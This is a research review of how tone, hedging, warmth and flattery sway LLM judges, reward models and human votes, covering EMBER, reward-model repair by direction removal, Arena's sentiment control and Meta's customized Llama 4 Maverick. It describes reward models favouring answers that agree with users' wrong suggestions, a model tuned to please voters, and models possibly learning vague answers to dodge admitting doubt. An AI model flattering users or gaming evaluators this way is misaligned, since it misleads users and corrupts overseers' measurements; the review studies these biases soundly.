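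*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception among the judges because it accepted more correct answers when they contained hedges. This appears to be a presentation error. The separate results for the two source datasets show that the columns for correct and incorrect answers are swapped for this judge in the main results. With the columns in the right order, its acceptance rate for correct answers written by GPT-4 fell from 91.7% to 88.5%, in line with the other judges.

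Larger models were usually more robust. The cleanest comparison is within the Llama 3 family, where hedges lowered the 8B model's acceptance rate for GPT-4's correct answers by 47 points and the 70B model's by only 3 points. But more capable models were not always more robust. GPT-4o was the least affected by hedges when it compared two answers, yet it was much more affected than Llama 3 70B when it checked answers against a reference.

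The wording of the hedges may account for part of the penalty. "I'm not sure" leaves a claim intact, but a judge could reasonably treat an answer that begins "I don't know" as a refusal to commit, and "seems unlikely" can reverse a claim if it appears in the wrong place. These last two phrases, together with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I cannot say for certain", made up almost a third of all the hedges.

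A small experiment with people suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Nine annotators, split into three groups, each checked 100 answers against references. Accuracy was 87.3% for the group that saw plain answers, 87.3% for confident answers and 87.0% for hedged answers. The experiment had too few people to detect a modest effect, but it suggests that hedging does not reduce human accuracy as much as it reduces that of Llama 3 8B, or even GPT-4o. The references probably helped. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive answers had to find the facts themselves. Annotators with references had little reason to use tone as a clue, but the LLM judges used it even when they had references.

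The penalty can also change which model appears to be better. The researchers had Llama 3 70B compare answers by GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Either answer could be right or wrong. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons with its original answers, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. A drop that large would be hard to justify when none of the claims had changed, although a fair judge might also have lowered GPT-4o's share, since needless hedging makes an answer somewhat worse.

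All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues did not include hedging in their retest, so their results do not show whether the judges of 2026 share this weakness. The trend with model size suggests that they would do better, but the newer judges reacted to tone at least as strongly as GPT-4o did, so improvement on hedging should not be assumed.

### Attempts to make judges less sensitive to tone

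One remedy is to have a model check for biasing elements before the judging begins. Ye and colleagues asked two models to identify these elements in prompts from their tests. GPT-4-Turbo identified emotional tone in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%. These rates measure only recognition, and noticing that an answer sounds angry is fairly easy. Claude's explanation in the dictionary example shows that a judge can describe the tone accurately and still base its verdict on it. A practical detector would also have to avoid flagging answers whose emotion suits the question.

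The EMBER researchers tried two changes to the instructions for a Llama 3 70B judge. One added the sentence "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving", where epistemic markers are expressions of certainty or doubt. The other asked the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judge lost when a correct answer contained a hedge. The last column covers answers by GPT-4.

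| Instructions | Choosing between a hedged correct answer and a plain wrong one | Checking a hedged correct answer against a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| With the warning | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 7.7 | 13.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning halved the loss in the first task and more than quadrupled it in the second. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* concludes that the reasoning and the warning both make judges more robust, though not fully, but both made the problem worse for correct answers in the second task. This may be partly because the warning said that the hedges "may be deceiving", which could make a judge more suspicious of a hedged answer instead of making it ignore the hedge. Longer reasoning may also give a judge more chances to treat the doubt as a reason to reject the answer.

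More detailed instructions did not help much in other experiments. Gao and colleagues compared a request for only a score with a rubric that set out criteria and asked for reasoning. The rubric lowered scores overall, but the relative penalty for altered answers stayed about the same. Splitting the typed decision models' verdicts into six criteria did not isolate the effect of tone either, since all six judgments moved in the same direction.

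A developer could tell the judge to disregard tone. CALM's instructions don't do this, but they do tell the judge to disregard length. Even so, when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with redundant phrases, the LLM judges of 2026 changed between 10 and 19 more verdicts per 100 than repeated judging would explain. An instruction about tone might work better, but it would also forbid the judge from penalizing insults.

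Sending only the uncertain verdicts to a second judge is not enough either. It would catch many of the problems in most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, because irrelevant changes mainly reversed close decisions. Typed decision models changed only 3% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability above 0.9, but adding emotion to the better answer reversed about half of such verdicts. Tone can also shift a probability without reversing the verdict, which matters if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training.

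Rewriting both answers in the same plain style before judging would remove the difference in tone. The rewriter would have to keep mistakes as well as correct claims, along with any hedge that reflects real doubt. This method would be wrong for a conversation about grief, where the judge should assess tone too.

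## Tests of reward models on hedging, warmth and flattery

Reward models penalize hedging heavily. Even a top-ranked one scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one in more than half of pairs. The evidence on warmth and flattery is less clear, partly because the people whose choices served as the standard disagreed among themselves about flattery. Most fixes change the models' training data or internal calculations, because standard reward models don't take written instructions.

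### Hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and reasoning. Four of the models were recent and ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The researchers wrote both correct and wrong answers in a plain version beginning "The answer is" and a hedged version beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

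For a reward model that can answer the questions, their ideal ranking of the four versions is the one that a good rater of overall quality would give. If r is the score, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the expression of uncertainty, then

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

The table shows how often each model scored the first-named answer higher, averaged over the four collections. The figures for plain pairs are calculated from the drops in accuracy that Fein and colleagues report. Each model's name includes its developer, the language model it started from and its size in billions of parameters.

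| Reward model | Plain correct over plain wrong | Hedged correct over plain wrong | Hedged wrong over plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 34% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, yet it usually scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell less, but it was already near chance on the plain pairs, so the smaller drop does not show robustness.

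All five models also scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones overall. The only exception on an individual dataset was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options.

A preference for the plain wrong answer could be reasonable if the reward model also ranked it above the plain correct answer. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions where each model ranked the plain pair correctly from those where it did not. On the questions they ranked correctly, the four newer models scored the plain correct answer above its hedged version 95% to 99% of the time. On the questions they ranked wrongly, where their own scores gave reason to doubt the correct answer, they still scored its plain version higher 74% to 94% of the time. The penalty for hedging depended only weakly on whether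 the model had ranked the plain answers correctly.

In the EMBER tests, LLM judges lost 5 to 30 points of accuracy in the equivalent comparison, and the best judges lost the least. The questions and hedges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The reward models probably did poorly partly because they score overall quality, whereas the EMBER judges were told to pick the correct answer. Scoring overall quality could justify a small penalty for hedging, but not one that ranks a wrong answer above a correct one.

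The test used a single hedge and one-sentence answers. Reward models mostly learn from longer replies, in which an opening "I'm not entirely sure" would make up much less of the text, so the penalty may be smaller there.

In a second test, Fein and colleagues labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence, adapting a method from Leng and colleagues' study of stated confidence. Ideally, a reward model would score the "high" label best on questions it can answer and the "low" label best on the others. The correlation between the best-scoring label and the model's correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest of the five models, and practically zero for DeBERTa.

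### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues then repaired the models without retraining them. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, which can be written as h. The researchers collected these lists for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that points from plain towards hedged wording. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

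h_new = h − (p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the list extends in the hedging direction. With only two numbers, for example, if p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then h_new = (0, 4). Two answers that differ only in the first number now get the same score, while differences in the second number still affect the score.

After this change, the four newer models preferred the hedged correct answer to the plain wrong one 60% to 75% of the time, within two percentage points of their accuracy on plain pairs. They also preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 5% to 26% before the change.

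Hedging still affected the repaired models' preferences. They favored the plain version of the correct answer 63% to 72% of the time when they had ranked the plain pair correctly, but only 33% to 48% of the time when they had ranked it wrongly. They therefore came closer to rewarding plain wording only when their ranking was correct.

The repair barely changed general performance, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 staying at about 70%. It also worked on wording outside the template. Among 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where the repair changed the preferred answer, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain, at 3.29 on a ten-point scale compared with 2.40. This confirms that the repair targeted hedging, but it doesn't show that the newly preferred answers were better.

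Removing the directions for explicit confidence labels had mixed results. It raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B had apparently made some sensible use of the labels, which the removal also eliminated. Removing the directions at half strength left that model's correlation unchanged, so developers would have to adjust the strength for each model.

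### Why the same repair failed for agreement

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggestion from the user to each question, in the form "I think the answer is". They kept only questions for which the reward model ranked the answers correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. DeBERTa did worst at 63%, followed by AllenAI-Llama-8B at 58%. The agreeing answers contained no praise or warm wording, so this result concerns content rather than tone.

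The researchers found a direction for agreement in the same way as for hedging, but removing it caused new problems. On MMLU, a set of academic questions, the removal reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 37% of the time, down from 83%. On the school mathematics questions, removing the direction increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%.

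Agreement with a user is sometimes good evidence of a correct answer, because the user may have suggested the right one. But the reward models represented agreement with right and wrong suggestions in much the same way. A simple classifier trained to tell the two apart from the models' internal numbers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent scores for hedged and plain answers were between 0.81 and 1.00. Removing one direction therefore could not eliminate harmful agreement while keeping the helpful kind.

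Warmth might cause the same problem, because a fix that made a reward model ignore kind wording in factual answers could also make it ignore kindness in replies to a grieving user.

### Flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features of AI answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared the answers in each pair, and the majority choice served as the human standard.

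To test sycophancy, the researchers used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They told GPT-4o to make the answers more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. These rewrites combined friendly wording with agreement, so the results don't show the effect of either one alone.

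The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same set of preference pairs from the developer Skywork. The reward models favored the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. Three LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The 41% figure is weak evidence that reward models misjudge flattery, because the human raters who set the standard often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average agreement of 74% for the sycophancy pairs, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. This implies that the raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if all three had chosen by coin toss. Some of the split votes may reflect real differences in taste, but no reward model could closely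 match such an inconsistent standard.

The results for vagueness are firmer. Vague answers made many broad claims with little detail, and the reward models favored them about 61% of the time. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. The implied rate of unanimous human votes was about 57%, much higher than for sycophancy. However, the three judges had co-written the study, because the questions concerned research on language processing, and they knew what the rewrites were meant to test.

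Vagueness lets a model avoid errors without admitting doubt, though it isn't an emotional tone. A model trained on scores that penalize hedges and reward vagueness could learn to give broad, safe answers instead of writing "I'm not sure". However, the two findings come from different sets of reward models, and neither study trained a model to test this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. Averaged across the five features, it was −0.12 for people, a slight dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model, a clear preference. These averages include jargon, vagueness and other features, so they don't show the effect of sycophancy alone.

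A reward model can greatly amplify a small imbalance in its training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, answers with jargon won 54% of comparisons against answers without it. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 21% of the time, but the reward models chose it 48% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may have won partly because it came with expert content, and the reward models rewarded the jargon itself.

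The penalty for hedging could have a similar origin. Zhou and colleagues found hedges only slightly more often in rejected texts than in chosen ones. That difference seems too small to explain a 23-point drop in accuracy unless training magnifies it. The explanation is also unproven because Zhou and colleagues did not study the datasets used to train the models that Fein and colleagues tested.

### Repair by added training pairs

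Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired their reward models with extra training data. They found preference pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and paired the result with the original chosen answer. For sycophancy, GPT-4o might add an opening such as "You're absolutely right to ask" to the rejected answer. The label would still favor the other answer, which teaches the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it flatters the user.

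Adding 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by about 23 points, and for jargon, by 17.

For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers explain that the reward models already favored sycophantic answers less than people did, so the training pushed them further in the wrong direction. The change could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 test pairs and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 11 points to an increase of almost 19.

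The design can overcorrect because the unwanted feature appears only in the rejected answers of the new pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to ignore flattery, but it can also learn to treat flattery as a sign of a bad answer. Treating warmth that way would replace one tone bias with another. A more balanced set would include pairs in which the warmer answer is chosen.

Length bias shows that this risk is real. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to math problems with correct ones of similar length, then made the correct ones nearly three times as long. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 50% to 84%, so it rewarded length. The developers of the four newer models had curated their data to remove that preference, and all four models became less accurate when the correct solution was longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81% to 56%, and removing its internal direction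 for length raised it to 76%.

Because of this reversal, a test of warmth that doesn't match answers for length could make an older reward model appear to reward warmth and a newer one appear to penalize it, even if warmth itself affects neither model's scores.

### Positive and negative words

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. Because the researchers tested every reply rather than a sample, they could identify the highest- and lowest-scoring ones with certainty.

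One Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Their lowest-scoring replies differed even more. The Gemma-based model's were mostly slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama-based model's were fragments of computer code.

The researchers tested sentiment with word lists that experts had rated from very negative to very positive. Positive words scored higher as answers to the "greatest thing" question, and in eight of the ten models the score depended more on how positive a positive word was than on how negative a negative word was. Negative words scored higher when the question was about the worst thing ever. The reward models therefore gave higher scores to words that suited the question rather than to cheerful words in every case.

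Christian and colleagues suggest that the way developers collect ratings may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. Developers usually ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse, and people attend more to good features when a question is framed positively. If so, a reward model might distinguish well between slightly and very warm answers but poorly between slightly and very hostile ones. The study did not test this. It also used one-word replies, in which tone can't be separated from content, since replacing "love" with "murder" changes the answer.

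### The influence of the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" came from the base model, the language model that the developer turned into a reward model. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals and achievement), such as "success" and "skills", or with communion (relationships with others), such as "friends" and "love".

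Across ten reward models and 27 positively framed versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring replies included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before instruction tuning.

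The researchers then trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma base on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. In other runs, roughly 100,000 pairs largely closed it, but did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen, which favored communion words even more than Gemma did. A pair of reward models from another group still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the base model.

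A reward model's preferences therefore don't come only from raters. Two developers could use the same ratings and still get reward models with different preferences. If this extends to tone, some of a reward model's preference for warm wording could come from its base model's pretraining text.

That extension is uncertain, because an answer can contain the word "love" and still be cold. Christian and colleagues write that preference training deals effectively with style and tone, whereas differences in values are more persistent. But they did not test tone, and the large penalties for hedging show that effective control of tone does not guarantee sensible preferences about it.

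Three reward models in *One Bias After Another* allow a rough comparison of the effects of base model and training. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B have different base models but share a training procedure, and hedging lowered their accuracy by 27 and 23 points. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the same base model as Skywork-Llama-8B but different training, and its accuracy fell by 23 points. Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion varied more with training than the hedging penalty did, at 31% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 58% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the base model matters less for these two biases than for the choice between "love" and "freedom".

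### Warm, cold and emotional answers

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of warmth. GPT-4o wrote answers to questions about values, such as whether family is important, and rewrote them to be warm or cold, confident or tentative, long or short, and easy or hard to read. Six models then chose between pairs of answers. Only two were trained reward models, both from Skywork, and the other four were LLM judges.

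When they had no information about the user, all six models leaned towards cold answers. This fits the finding that LLM judges mark emotional answers down, but contrasts with the high ratings people gave to empathic replies. The models may have been favoring formality rather than coldness, because the cold answers were also formal. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a professional register from the text used to train them to follow instructions. The results on confidence are unclear. According to one passage of the study, only GPT-4.1 Mini favored confident answers, but according to another, five of the six models preferred long and confident answers.

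The study mainly tested whether a model can follow a user's stated tastes. Each user profile contained about 200 statements of values and four of style, such as a preference for warm or tentative answers. In less than 75% of cases, the best models picked the answer that fitted the profile. When models were given only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, though the researchers had kept only pairs that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. Accuracy was similar for most styles but about three points lower for warmth.

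The models followed stated style more readily than stated values. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values but was written in a style the user disliked, while the other matched the preferred style but fit the user's values less well. Without guidance on which mattered more, the models favored the answer in the preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points. The margin was largest, at 47 points, for the Skywork reward model based on Qwen. The preference remained when the researchers gave the models four statements of each kind, so the length of the values list was not the only cause.

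A profile could therefore help a reward model reward warmth only for users who want it, but it could also make the model favor a tone the user likes over a suitable answer. This test concerns values, where there is no correct answer, so it does not show whether a reward model would also accept a factual error written in the user's favorite style.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied emotion in answers that people had rated in real conversations. For each of two public datasets, they trained the same small reward model on 25 different selections of the data. Each preference pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. If a reward model ranked a pair correctly only after training on it, the model had probably memorized that pair instead of applying a general rule.

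The researchers used other models to label 84 features of each answer, including 28 for emotion and sentiment, four for politeness and three for sycophancy. They estimated how well these features, along with information about the users and the models that wrote the answers, predicted memorization. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 models, the strongest predictors were which model had written an answer, how strongly the user preferred it and how long or complex it was. Compliance with the request was a somewhat weaker predictor, and emotion and politeness were not among the leading groups of features.

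This is only weak evidence that reward models ignore emotion. Ordinary AI answers may vary too little in emotion for the effect to appear, and memorization is not the same as a high score. Tone could also explain part of the influence of model identity. If users liked a model that happened to write warmly, the reward model could learn to favor its whole writing style, which the emotion labels might miss. Fein and colleagues likewise found that scores changed slightly depending on how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing.

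The sycophancy labels contributed little overall, except that the reward models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question. The models apparently underestimated how much some users liked this, which fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models favor sycophantic answers slightly less often than people do.

As Bharadwaj and colleagues note, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that preferences for lists, emojis and other stylistic markers are widespread in models that judge answers, and that preference training easily amplifies them. An experimenter could compare smiling-face emojis with neutral ones such as arrows to test whether the preference for emojis comes from their emotional tone or their formatting.

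### Tones with little or no testing

None of these experiments tested whether a reward model scores the same answer differently when it is rewritten in an anxious, sad or angry tone. Results based on single negative words or automatic emotion labels do not test this, because neither method keeps the content fixed. The closest results come from the retest by Lukassen and colleagues, in which typed decision models, a related kind of rater, marked down correct answers in all three tones.

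Warmth has had more attention, but these studies did not test it in combination with factual correctness, as they did with hedging, so it is unclear whether a reward model would score a warm wrong answer above a plain correct one.

The hedging test would be easy to adapt to emotional tone. Researchers could put "Oh no, what a frightening wait" or "It's good that you're looking out for your child" before correct and wrong answers about chickenpox, and compare the scores with those of the plain versions. They would also need a neutral opening of the same length, such as a remark that the question is about a childhood illness, because several of the newer reward models penalize extra words regardless of tone.

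## Tone in public votes and preference datasets

People who vote on AI answers tend to choose enthusiastic answers over neutral ones, whereas the LLM judges in the CALM tests marked emotional answers down, even cheerful ones. The votes cover far more kinds of request than the experiments, but the tone of the answers was not randomly assigned. In other human preference datasets, the advantage of a positive tone ranges from large to almost none.

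### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Researchers at UC Berkeley started Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, according to Contrary Research. Its users vote for one of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* that users had cast more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models by 2024.

Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. Arena uses it to estimate one strength, β, for each AI model rather than a score for each answer. Votes for an AI model's answers raise its β, whether voters liked the answers' accuracy or manner.

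To separate the two, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control" in August 2024. They added differences in style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z measures how much more of a style feature answer A has than answer B, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, z is 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, z is 0.33. The other features were counts of headings, lists and bold passages, and they mattered less than length. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

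### Adding tone to the regression

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to "sentiment control" by adding the number of emojis and a label for tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and classified the chatbot's side of it as very positive (extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful), positive (friendly and supportive), neutral (calm and factual), negative (mildly critical, frustrated or slightly dismissive) or very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive).

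None of these categories fits an anxious answer, and a sad one would fit only awkwardly. They also mix tone with content, since a "mildly critical" answer may be a fair verdict on a user's bad essay.

In the regression, a positive tone helped an answer win. After adjustment for tone, length and formatting, the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose noticeably. Because the adjustment combined all three factors, these shifts do not show how much tone alone contributed.

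Arena also published simple win rates for pairs of answers with different tones. The table converts four of them into score gaps.

| Comparison | Wins for the first tone | Gap in log-odds | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive against negative | 78% | 1.27 | 220 |
| Very positive against neutral | 64% | 0.58 | 100 |
| Very negative against negative | 65% | 0.62 | 108 |
| Very negative against neutral | 54% | 0.16 | 28 |

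The conversion inverts the Bradley-Terry formula. If the first answer wins with probability p, the gap between the two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). For a 64% win rate, that is ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.58. Elo, the rating scale used in chess, multiplies this gap by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, which gives about 100 points.

A gap of 0.58 would be large if tone alone caused it. In the chickenpox example, the correct answer scored 0.5 higher than the wrong one. If the wrong answer gained 0.58 for its enthusiasm, it would win 52% of the time.

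Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative. Arena suggests that voters may find neutral answers disengaged, especially in creative or open-ended tasks. If the gaps in the table add up as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, neutral answers would beat negative ones between 61% and 67% of the time.

Surprisingly, very negative answers succeeded where mildly negative ones failed. Arena attributes this to users who ask for rudeness with prompts such as "Roast me", which a polite deflection does not satisfy. This explanation is plausible, though Arena did not test it by removing such prompts. If it is right, the 54% reflects these requests rather than a general taste for hostile answers.

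### Why 64% is not the effect of tone

The win rates do not control for other differences between the answers. An enthusiastic answer may also have been longer or better, or a stronger model may have written it.

Topic affects the 64% figure by influencing which votes enter the comparison, though a cheerful subject cannot by itself decide a vote, because both answers respond to the same prompt. Two answers to an algebra problem will usually both be neutral, so the pair cannot be used to compare very positive answers with neutral ones. A request for a birthday poem is more likely to produce one answer of each kind, and the neutral one may simply be a dull poem. The 64% therefore comes mostly from prompts on which at least one model gave a very positive answer.

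The regression partly addresses this problem. It estimates a separate strength for each model, so tone would not receive a weight just because better models tended to be more cheerful. But it cannot remove differences in quality among a single model's answers, which might sound enthusiastic when they contain plenty of useful material and flat when they misinterpret the question.

Arena also ran the regression with only tone and emojis, leaving out length and formatting, and reports that positive tone still had a strong effect. This check is weaker than it appears because voters still saw the length and formatting of the answers. If cheerful answers also tended to be longer and have more bold type, the weight for tone would now include some of the effect of those features on votes. Arena describes the analysis as observational and warns that positive tone may go together with quality.

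### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, one model's success on Arena drew attention to how much style might matter. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached second place on Arena around the same time, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a different version that Meta had optimized for conversation.

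heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that the label "Experimental" was accurate. Arena's operators still objected. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They changed their policies, published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the released version to the site. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

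The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customized version's answers in the published contests as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured the difference by giving the released version the same prompts and having Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two answers on 40 traits. Their measure, called strength, equals the share of pairs in which one version showed more of a trait minus the share in which it showed less. A strength of 0.92 means that the version showed more of the trait in at least 92% of pairs.

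The experimental version scored 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for friendliness, 0.92 for complimenting the user's question and 0.87 for expressing emotion. It also scored 0.97 for length and 0.96 for bold and italic text. Because nearly every answer was warmer, longer and more heavily formatted, we can't tell how many of its votes came from tone. Still, this version, which was built to please voters, had a far more emotional style than the one Meta released.

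### A dataset in which tone hardly seems to matter

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found almost no relationship between tone and preference in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from which Sharma and colleagues drew their 15,000 pairs. The dataset contains about 169,000 pairs, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Being the chosen answer had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with markers of politeness. Oprea and Bâra also used an automatic emotion labeler, which detected slightly more joy and love in the chosen texts and slightly more anger in the rejected ones, but the two groups were very similar.

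Crude measurement could explain much of this result. A correlation of this kind compares all the chosen texts with all the rejected ones, although the raters compared two answers to the same prompt. Answers about illness will mostly contain negative words and answers about holidays positive ones, whichever answer the rater preferred. Suppose sentiment runs from −1 to +1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the chosen answer in every pair scores exactly 0.03 higher than the rejected one. Raters would then have preferred the more positive answer every time, but the correlation would be only about 0.017.

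Scoring shared text may have hidden the difference further by making the two entries in a pair look more alike. In HH-RLHF, each entry contains a whole conversation, and the two entries in a pair are usually identical until the last reply. Oprea and Bâra report an average length of about 950 characters for "responses" and a maximum of nearly 11,000, which suggests they measured whole conversations in this part of the study. Their refusal indicator also flagged 72% to 73% of both chosen and rejected texts, far too many for ordinary replies.

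Better measurement would probably not reveal a large effect. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, even when Sharma and colleagues compared the two answers within each pair. Tone seems to have mattered less in this dataset than the Arena win rates suggest, but the near-zero correlations make the difference look larger than it is.

### Different datasets reward different tones

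Findeis and colleagues also applied their method to human choices in three datasets. The Arena sample has 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations with participants from many countries, and many of the conversations are about values or controversial topics.

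For each trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the answer that showed more of it, or marked the trait as irrelevant to the pair. The researchers measured how well these picks agreed with the human choices using Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance agreement is fixed at one half here, so the proportion of the time that the answer with more of the trait won is (1 + κ) / 2. For example, friendliness in MultiPref has a κ of 0.42, so the friendlier answer won 71% of the time.

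| Answer with more of this trait | Wins in MultiPref | Wins on Arena | Wins in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| Empathy | 73% | 54% | 64% |
| Politeness | 71% | 51% | 63% |
| Enthusiasm | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| Expressed emotion | 72% | 58% | 50% |
| Confident statements | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| Acknowledged limits or uncertainty | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| Length | 68% | 58% | 64% |
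| Factual correctness | 76% | 68% | 76% |

Friendly, empathetic and polite answers tended to win in MultiPref and PRISM, but these traits made little difference on Arena. Confident statements had a more stable advantage, with win rates of 61% to 65%. Answers that acknowledged uncertainty lost more often than they won on Arena, but not in MultiPref. The Arena result is consistent with the penalty for hedging in other human ratings.

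Ratings of offensive answers depend strongly on the setting. The more offensive answer won 87% of the time on Arena, 29% in PRISM and 15% in MultiPref. The Arena figure comes from only 70 of the 10,000 comparisons, which is consistent with a few users asking for insults. Answers that agreed with the user even when the user was wrong won 65% of the time on Arena and 32% in MultiPref, though such cases made up only about 5% and 2% of pairs, respectively.

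The 53% for friendliness on Arena and Arena's own 64% for very positive answers describe different contrasts, so they need not conflict. Gemini could label one answer as friendlier because of a single extra phrase, while the 64% compares extremely enthusiastic answers with flat ones. The votes also come from different periods, since the sentiment-control ranking includes models from 2025.

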